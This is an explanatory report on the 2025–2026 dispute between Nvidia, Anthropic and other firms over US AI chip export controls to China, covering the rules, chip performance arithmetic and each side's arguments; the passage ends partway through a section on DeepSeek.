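# Chip vendors and AI developers in the 2025 dispute over US chip exports to China

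## AI chips, export controls and the companies involved

In 2025, several of the largest American technology companies disagreed over whether the United States should allow AI chip sales to China. Nvidia, which sells most of the processors used for AI, lobbied against limits on its exports. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a user of Nvidia's chips, urged the government to tighten them. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power, backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chip vendors to serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

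The companies disagreed about facts as well as policy: how useful a chip with reduced performance is to a Chinese developer, whether Chinese customers who buy American chips stay dependent on them, and how many chips smugglers were bringing into China despite the controls. Each company stood to gain or lose money from the outcome. Government policy changed direction several times while they argued. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the one Washington had blocked that spring. But by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

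### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor handles only a few streams of instructions at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia originally made for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs. The chips are scarce because only a few companies can manufacture them and because they need specialised memory that is also in short supply.

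Developers use the chips for training, which builds a model by passing huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its weights, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of linked chips for months. Inference continues for as long as people use the model. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters that by April 2025 inference was fast becoming the biggest part of the AI chip market.

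A chip can be good at one of these jobs and mediocre at the other. Processing speed is the number of operations it can perform each second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move to and from its memory each second, and it matters because the weights sit in memory and must travel to the arithmetic units before the chip can use them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, relates the two through a standard formula called the roofline model:

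achievable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is peak processing speed, B is memory bandwidth, and I is the arithmetic intensity of the job, the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches.

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory. It therefore reaches full speed only on work that performs at least about 295 operations on each byte it fetches. Training usually meets that threshold because the chip fetches a block of weights once and applies it to thousands of words. So does prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's whole prompt at once. In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a single user, the chip has to fetch each weight again for every token, and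 each two-byte weight is used in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. That is about one operation per byte, so the H100 can use roughly a third of one per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

Operators raise that share by serving many users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. The gain is limited because each conversation has its own stored context, and the step in which the model reads that context remains constrained by bandwidth however many users share the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. For decode, a watt used for memory bandwidth therefore produces more text than a watt used for arithmetic, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026).

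A chip's rated memory bandwidth is still only an upper limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed four Nvidia chips running small models for one user at a time. The L4, a modest chip rated at 300 gigabytes a second, achieved about 81% of its rated bandwidth, while the H100 achieved 27%. The H100's rated bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but at those percentages it would be only about four times as fast. The shortfall may well be different in large data centres, which run bigger models for many users, but it is a reason for caution about comparisons based only on specification sheets.

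### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled products and specifies which destinations require an export licence. BIS and other agencies review licence applications under a preset policy. Under a presumption of approval, the seller can expect a licence. Under case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each sale, and a presumption of denial is close to a ban. The government can also notify a company directly that a product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia in April 2025 over the H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for China.

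AI chips came under this system in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered the chips, computers containing them, certain chipmaking equipment, and exports destined for supercomputers. The stated purpose was to slow China's military modernisation and its surveillance programmes. The rule covered a chip only if both its processing speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, exceeded set thresholds. A vendor could therefore keep a fast processor outside the control by reducing its interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia began designing chips that came as close as possible to the limits.

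BIS closed that route a year later. As the National Law Review explains, the October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so that speed alone could bring a chip under control. The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the numbers

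The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence, and the US government reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

The H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the threshold. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts only ordinary, dense calculations. *U.S. Moves to Expand AI Export Restrictions* equates 507 million TPP with about 32,000 H100s, which gives almost exactly the same value per chip. The threshold is just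 below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip rated at 4,992. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the A100 was among the products that the 2022 controls cut off from China.

Buyers could also have evaded a threshold on speed alone by linking many small chips to match one large one. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS added a second test, performance density, to prevent that. Density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. If a vendor halved an 800-square-millimetre design with a TPP of 4,800, each half would have a TPP of 2,400, well under the main threshold, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 6. Chips of intermediate speed and density fall into a lower band with lighter conditions.

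Neither test measures memory bandwidth, so a chip could stay under both limits and still run inference quickly. Nvidia built the H20 to do this.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China, to countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to Chinese-owned companies operating there. Some objections BIS received were early versions of arguments made in 2025. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American chips. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls as narrow as its security aims allowed.

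In its last days the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it released on 13 January 2025 and published two days later. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen allies could buy without limit, China and other adversaries remained effectively blocked, and most other countries were each capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the legal figure for the cap as 790 million TPP (total processing performance). The rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 chips, doubled the cap for governments that signed security agreements with Washington, and let approved companies buy far more, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*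 (2025). It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

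That announcement did not remove the text from the regulations, which led to doubts, reported by Quartz (2026), about whether Chinese AI companies could now buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance at the end of May that the 2023 requirement had applied to such buyers all along. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that also covered rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s.

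Policy on direct sales to China had loosened in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. To qualify, a chip must have both a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, a condition similar in aim to the GAIN AI Act.

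### Who sells to whom

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. AMD is its main American rival. Their largest customers are cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power to model developers. Smaller companies called neoclouds do the same. Al Jazeera reported in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) that Nvidia would require neoclouds to verify who uses its chips and where. Until April 2025, Chinese companies were also substantial customers, and Nellis and Freifeld reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were increasing their orders for the H20. Huawei, which makes the Ascend line of AI chips, competes with Nvidia to supply those Chinese companies.

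Amazon and Google buy chips from Nvidia but also design their own AI chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), both of which Anthropic uses. They also own shares in Anthropic. Its filing to go public projects that Amazon will own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

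Anthropic, in turn, has committed to pay for computing capacity even if it leaves some of it idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The cloud providers also resell Anthropic's models to their own customers. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). All these figures date from autumn 2026, when Anthropic was larger and more closely tied to the cloud providers than when it entered the dispute.

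In November 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft committed up to $5 billion. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts and counted eighteen relationships. Nvidia is one of the companies the prospectus names.

### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
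|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration releases the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| 9 April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China. |
| 15 April 2025 | Nvidia announces $5.5 billion in charges on the H20, Nellis and Freifeld report. |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July 2025 | The administration assures Nvidia that it can resume H20 sales, according to Becher. |
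| August 2025 | The government announces that it will take 15% of the proceeds of those sales. |
| October 2025 | The Senate passes its version of the annual defence bill (the NDAA) with the GAIN AI Act in it. |
| October 2025 | Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discuss chip purchases in South Korea, ABC News reports. |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. |
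| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the final NDAA. |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences. |
| November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive, and the board reinstates Huang 11 days later. |
| 18 November 2026 | Bloomberg reports that Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China. |
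| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia announces new export compliance measures. |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee. |

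## Nvidia's case against tighter export controls

In 2025 Nvidia fought both the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited its sales to most of the world, and the April licence requirement that cut off its H20 sales to China. It attacked the Diffusion Rule mainly as government interference in a global market. Against the H20 restriction, it argued that refusing to sell chips to China would eventually weaken the United States as well as Nvidia.

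### The objection to the AI Diffusion Rule

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, responded to the rule in a post Nvidia published in January 2025, shortly before President Trump took office. Finkle wrote that the Biden administration had drafted a "200+ page regulatory morass" in secret and without proper legislative review. He said the rule would give officials control over how American companies design and market chips, computers and software around the world, and would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He argued that foreign companies and universities were building on American technology and that their demand supported growth in the United States.

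Finkle said little about China. He called the rule's "anti-China" purpose a guise and focused on its effects elsewhere. The rule would have changed most in those other markets, because Chinese buyers already faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia relied heavily on those markets. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more abroad than in the United States and that China supplied 17% of its revenue. More than a third therefore came from other foreign countries, although some were allies that the rule would have left uncapped. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule and, like Nvidia, they failed.

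Finkle claimed that the Diffusion Rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs, which made it sound closer to a control on household computers than it was. The October 2023 rule did restrict a gaming card, the RTX 4090, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing of August 2026. But in the same filing, Nvidia describes the Diffusion Rule as a worldwide licence requirement on its data-centre products, and the examples it gives are all data-centre chips and systems.

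Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expanded on the objection on 19 May 2025, six days after the Commerce Department announced the rescission. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he described AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, then data centres, models and applications. He argued that a rule that rationed chips to preserve an American lead in models would protect "one layer at the expense of everything else". He also thought the rule was based on the mistaken assumption that only the United States could supply AI technology.

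That criticism holds only if a country that had reached its cap could have bought a useful substitute elsewhere before the caps expired in 2027. Finkle named no such product, though Huang named a supplier. Speaking in Washington on 30 April, he described China as "right behind us" and, Fortune reported, singled out Huawei as a rival. A separate question is whether Huawei could make enough chips for foreign as well as Chinese customers. The case against the China restrictions also depends on the answer.

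### From Chinese researchers to world standards

Huang made his China argument most concisely on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, seven weeks after the government restricted the H20. (Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar, so the call covered February to April 2025.) He began by claiming that American policy could not stop China from developing AI: "The question is not whether China will have AI, it already does." He argued that Washington could instead influence whether Chinese developers built on American chips and software or on Chinese ones.

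As evidence, Huang cited China's talent and its recent models, particularly those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 for anyone to download. DeepSeek is good evidence of Chinese skill but weaker evidence that China can do without American hardware, because it built its model on Nvidia chips, as Huang told reporters at the Computex trade show in Taiwan.

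Huang's claim about talent also varied. On the earnings call he said that half of the world's AI researchers were based in China. In the Stratechery interview, nine days earlier, he said that half of them "are Chinese", and mentioned the many who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The difference matters because export controls on China do not affect which chips a Chinese researcher uses in San Francisco. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China but only 28% worked there. By that measure, Huang's "half" is roughly right for where researchers come from but far too high for where they work. His argument does not depend on the higher figure, since 28% is still a large share.

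Nvidia's argument depends on the restrictions having little effect on how fast Chinese AI advances, which is a stronger claim than that China will have AI of some kind. Huang argued that quantity can replace quality. He told reporters at Computex that a data centre, unlike a phone, can use two or four chips if one is too slow. That takes more electricity and space, but China has cheap power and plenty of land. In the transcript published by Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure* (2025), he concludes that Chinese customers would respond to the H20 ban by buying more chips from Huawei and from start-ups. That July, he told Chinese state television that the country's AI would advance even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025). The substitution works only if someone can manufacture the extra chips. If it takes three Chinese chips to replace one H20, China's factories have to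 produce three times as many.

In the Stratechery interview, Huang described a loop in which a platform with many installed chips attracts programmers, their programs make the platform more useful, and its usefulness sells more chips. On this argument, Chinese programmers would start the same loop on a Chinese platform if they were cut off from Nvidia. The mechanism is familiar from operating systems and phones, and few people in the industry dispute it. Its speed depends on how hard it is for programmers to switch platforms.

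Huang then argued that a ban removes Chinese chipmakers' strongest competitor from their market and so gives them the revenue to improve. At Computex he said that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up their work, and that those companies would be delighted if Nvidia never returned. This argument assumes that a lack of customers was holding Chinese chipmakers back. If Huawei could already sell every AI chip it could make, removing Nvidia would bring it better prices and more committed customers but few extra sales. A shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity, which American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to create, would then limit Huawei's growth more than competition from Nvidia did.

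The argument also assumes that US restrictions are what protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, which later events complicated. According to Nvidia's August 2026 filing, the US government granted licences for some H20 sales from August 2025 and for small quantities of H200s from February 2026, but the Chinese government restricted purchases of both. Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its licences allowed. Beijing was now protecting its chipmakers itself, and US permission was no longer enough to bring Nvidia back. A defender of Huang's view can answer that Beijing turned against Nvidia only after Washington had shown that it might cut off supplies at any time. The filing gives some support to that answer, reporting that after US legislators proposed mandatory features for exported chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities,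 which discouraged buyers. But a government that wanted self-sufficiency would have had reasons to favour its own suppliers whatever Washington did, and the sequence of events does not show which motive counted for more.

Huang also argued on the earnings call that whoever won in China was positioned to lead worldwide, and called the country "a springboard to global success". He expected Chinese vendors, once they were strong at home, to export their chips and software to countries that were just starting to build AI data centres, and eventually to influence later technologies such as 6G mobile networks. When Stratechery asked whether the new chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had brought American policy halfway to where it should be, he said they had brought it about 10% of the way and that access to China was the other 90%.

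DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen release open models that anyone can run, and people far outside China use them. When a developer tunes a model for Nvidia chips, every later user has a reason to buy them. Huang was concerned that if Chinese developers tuned their models for Huawei's chips instead, this advantage would pass to Huawei, including in countries where Nvidia could still sell freely.

All of this was a prediction in 2025. By August 2026 Nvidia was presenting it as fact, writing in its quarterly filing that its exclusion from China had "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". The passage gives no figures for those competitors' sales or developers, and Nvidia's own sales showed no sign of the challenge. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. The worldwide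 harm therefore remained a forecast, although the sales figures do not refute Huang, because global demand for AI chips was high enough to hide a loss of position and platforms change over years.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Huang's argument about developers rests on CUDA, the programming software that Nvidia introduced in 2007. CUDA lets a programmer write ordinary code with a few additions that divide a calculation among the thousands of small arithmetic units on a graphics processor. Nvidia has since built libraries of ready-made routines on top of it for the operations that AI models use most, and its engineers tune these for each new generation of chips. Nvidia also sells larger packages that run on CUDA for industries including self-driving cars and healthcare.

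Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and the framework calls Nvidia's libraries when it runs on Nvidia chips. The same description can in principle run on a competitor's chip through the competitor's libraries, but a company that switches has to replace any routines its engineers wrote for speed, adopt different software for passing data between chips, find out why some operations have become slow or give slightly different results, and retrain its staff. An obscure fault in a long training run can cost more than the company saved by buying discounted hardware.

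Customers also benefit from staying with Nvidia because its new chips remain compatible with old CUDA programs and its software updates make existing chips faster. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the earnings call that the company had quadrupled the inference performance of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in two years. The Henry Fund (2025), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, counted more than six million CUDA developers and cited "software lock-in" as a reason to expect Nvidia's profit margins to widen.

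The cost of moving is largely a fixed sum, whereas the saving grows with the number of chips, so the decision can be put as a simple inequality. Changing suppliers pays when

d × S > C

where S is what the company plans to spend on chips, d is the discount a competitor offers for the same amount of useful computing, and C is the cost of moving the software. Suppose the discount is 10% and the move costs $40 million. A company that spends $1 billion on chips saves $100 million and should move, while one that spends $50 million saves only $5 million and should stay. The break-even point is $400 million. The figures are invented, but the pattern fits the industry, where Google and Amazon could afford to design their own chips. CUDA therefore slows customers down without holding the largest ones in place, and China's biggest buyers are very large.

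Under a ban on Nvidia chips, a customer must switch suppliers or do without new chips, so it no longer weighs a rival's discount against the cost of switching. Once it has switched, lock-in favors the new supplier. If Nvidia later returns, it has to offer a discount large enough to persuade the customer to switch back. Huang's argument is urgent because, on this reasoning, even a temporary ban could do lasting damage to Nvidia's position.

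The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Nvidia. If CUDA is hard to leave, cutting China off seriously hampers Chinese developers, which is what supporters of controls want. If it is easy to leave, continued sales would not keep Chinese developers dependent for long. Nvidia's position is consistent only if developers stay with CUDA while they can buy the chips and abandon it fairly quickly once they cannot. They could behave this way if switching takes a one-time effort, but a company that keeps a second version of its software ready for Chinese chips while still buying Nvidia's could switch without that effort. Beijing had strong reason to encourage companies to do this, with or without an American ban.

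### Huang's figures for the Chinese market

Huang supported the argument with figures for the size of the Chinese market and Nvidia's share of it. He began citing the market's size publicly in early May 2025, when Lim (2025), in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*, reported his warning about losing access. Nvidia's share reached zero that autumn, according to Ma (2025) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, and was still zero the following spring, according to Tech Newsday's *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero* (2026).

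| Date | Size of the Chinese market | Nvidia's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | $50 billion | – | Lim |
| 19 May 2025 | About $50 billion a year | – | Stratechery |
| 21 May 2025 | Probably $50 billion in 2026 | 50%, down from nearly 95% four years earlier | Tom's Hardware |
| 28 May 2025 | Will grow to nearly $50 billion (Kress) | – | Nvidia |
| October 2025 | – | 0%, down from 95% | Ma |
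| May 2026 | – | 0% | Tech Newsday |

Nvidia's executives used the $50 billion figure both as a forecast and as the current size of the Chinese market. On the earnings call, Kress said the market would grow to that size, and a few minutes later Huang described "the $50 billion China market" as already closed to American companies.

Nvidia's sales figures suggest that Huang's estimate of the Chinese market was roughly the right size. Kress said that the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the restriction took full effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and lost about $8 billion of orders for the following quarter. Without the restriction, Nvidia would have sold about $15 billion of H20s in six months, or $30 billion a year. If that was half of the market, as Huang said, the whole market was worth about $60 billion a year. That figure may be too high, because Chinese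 customers who feared a ban had reason to order early.

The share figures are harder to verify because Huang did not say how he calculated them. The figure of nearly 95% dates from the beginning of the Biden administration in 2021, well over a year before the first AI chip controls, so some of the decline may have come before the controls. The later fall from 50% to zero had a more direct cause, because the government had stopped sales of the only data-centre chip Nvidia then designed for China.

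The fall in Nvidia's market share in China measures the harm to Nvidia. At Computex, Huang presented it as proof that the policy had failed, saying that the company had lost revenue "and nothing changed". But he also said that Chinese researchers who could not get enough Nvidia chips would use "the second best". Someone who wants to slow Chinese AI would count that as a success for as long as the alternatives stayed worse. The disagreement is about how long that would be, which market shares cannot show.

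The loss was large but modest beside Nvidia's growth elsewhere. The company eventually took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, $1 billion less than it first announced, because it could reuse some of the materials. By mid-2026 its sales were running at about $385 billion a year, so an entire Chinese market of $50 billion would have added 13%. By then Huang was telling investors to expect nothing from China and said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*. He still thought this was a mistake for the United States, and said in the interview Tech Newsday reported that conceding a market of that size "probably does not make a lot of strategic sense".

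### AMD, the industry association and David Sacks

Other chip companies made some of the same arguments. In January 2025, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said the Diffusion Rule would hurt them by giving up strategic markets to competitors, Fortune reported. His argument was similar to Finkle's, and neither depended on CUDA.

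AMD also had a direct stake in China. Like Nvidia, it had designed a reduced-capability chip for Chinese customers, the MI308, and in April 2025 it warned investors that the new licence requirement could cost it up to $800 million in charges. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that other technology would take the place of American technology if the latter could not spread around the world, and that widespread use helped technology improve. She also accepted that national security required some controls, and asked for simpler rules. AMD's agreement with Nvidia slightly strengthens the case because AMD has no interest in preserving Nvidia's CUDA software, the main obstacle to selling its own chips, but both companies had the same incentive to argue for the value of exports.

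David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the most prominent supporter of this view inside the government. In June 2025 he said that China was at most about two years behind the United States in chip design, and warned that excessive restrictions would leave foreign markets to Huawei. When the administration agreed in July to let H20 sales resume, he argued that Nvidia could win a large part of the Chinese market with a less capable chip, and that Washington should not hand all of it to Huawei.

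Sacks wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of China and compete there with weaker ones, a distinction that Huang did not emphasise. This approach assumes that a chip can be good enough to stop customers switching to Huawei but too weak to give Chinese developers much of an advantage. Huang complained at the time that there was no longer room for such a chip, telling analysts in May that Nvidia could not reduce its Hopper chips any further and still have a product to sell.

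### Huang's position in December 2026

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, ten days after Nvidia's board reinstated him and while the company was under scrutiny over smuggled chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

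In his prepared testimony, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had concentrated for over 30 years on technology and growth and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He explained that he and the company now saw more clearly the methods that China and others might use to obtain restricted technology. This admission was about security, and he did not withdraw the economic argument. The first principle he gave the committee was that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

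Huang's emphasis had changed considerably since Computex. He wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply fully. He did not ask the senators to reopen the Chinese market or call the controls a failure. He also endorsed the principle that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act that Nvidia had opposed. He told the committee that preventing smuggling was too complex for any company to manage alone, whereas in 2025 he had spoken of Chinese developers chiefly as talented customers whom Nvidia could win or lose.

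## Anthropic's case for tighter controls, and where other developers stood

Anthropic regarded Chinese developers as competitors whom a shortage of chips would hold back, and it wanted the shortage to last, whereas Nvidia regarded them as customers it could keep. Anthropic made its case publicly four times in the first half of 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in January, and the company sent the White House a submission on the planned AI Action Plan in March. It filed a comment on the AI Diffusion Rule at the end of April, and its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June.

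Anthropic consistently argued that a model's ability depends on computing power, and that efficiency gains do not reduce the demand for chips because developers use them to build stronger models. It also argued that China could not yet make enough good chips, and that a lead over China would make democracies safer.

### Computing power and efficiency

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's results improve smoothly as its developer puts more computing power into training it. He and his co-founders were among the first to document the pattern, when they worked at OpenAI. To illustrate it, he supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so on these invented figures

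share of tasks solved = 20% + 20% × log₁₀(m × C)

where C is the training budget in millions of dollars and m, which starts at 1, is efficiency.

Efficiency rises as developers find better model designs and better ways to use their hardware. Amodei guessed that it was growing about fourfold a year. He argues that these gains lead developers to buy more chips, because a more capable model is worth so much that companies put all the savings into training one. If efficiency doubles, a developer could build last year's model for half the money, but its competitors would be using the same discovery to build a better model for the full amount.

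If American and Chinese developers both learn of a discovery, m rises equally for both and the gap between them still depends on how much computing power each has. The formula also gives a rough idea of how large that gap is in time. A developer with less computing power reaches the leader's present level after

delay in years = log R ÷ log g

where R is the leader's advantage in computing power and g is the factor by which the follower's effective computing power (m × C) grows each year. Suppose that efficiency grows fourfold and the follower also triples its computing power, the rate Anthropic cites for Chinese developers, so that g is 12. A tenfold advantage then puts the follower about 11 months behind, and a hundredfold advantage about 22 months. On Amodei's own assumptions, export controls buy a year or two, and their value depends on what happens in that time.

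### China's supply of chips

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them too, because Huawei's chips were weaker and the company did not seem to make enough of them even for the Chinese market.

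Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supplies most of the evidence for this step, including a comparison of two generations of chips from each company:

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | Power (watts) | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
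| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

Huawei started level with Nvidia in speed per watt but fell behind, improving by 14% between the two generations while Nvidia improved by 167%. But electricity is the resource China is least short of, so a Chinese company can use twice the power. In December, Anthropic's head of national security conceded to a Senate subcommittee that China had added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

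China would have more trouble finding enough chips. According to Anthropic's comment, only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out of the factory free of defects, with no improvement since 2020. Citing testimony by Commerce Department officials, Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that factories produced roughly a hundred times as many of them. Those figures imply a gap of about 400 to one in new computing power, so China's position depended on what it could import. Amodei thought a million chips would be hard to smuggle, but legal sales could reach that scale. By the comment's figures, Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, and Anthropic wanted that chip banned too.

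The comment's claim that the controls had "seemingly" slowed China is weaker. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, since late 2021, American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates the ratio between them more than quadruples in three years. However, the first AI chip controls came in October 2022, almost a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so they may have prolonged it but cannot have started it. The comment also notes that Epoch considered some of its estimates speculative.

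Anthropic also warned that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much in countries limited to older chips as in those with the latest ones. If chips double in performance every two years, as Anthropic wrote in its comment, a tenfold gap takes nearly seven years to open. The warning therefore fits a country still using chips from about 2020, when the A100 came out. China was not going to be in that position, since a table in the same comment lists a Huawei chip two and a half times as fast as the A100.

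### DeepSeek as evidence for each side

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. The company put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, and it seemed to many people that a clever developer didn't need huge numbers of chips.

Amodei replied partly with a cost calculation. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars. A year of normal progress would make a model of the same quality about four times cheaper. He also estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was weaker than Sonnet by a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a cost about eight times lower would have been "on trend". He concluded that DeepSeek had done excellent engineering but had not changed the economics of AI. He considered it new and important that a Chinese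 company had been first to show the expected saving.

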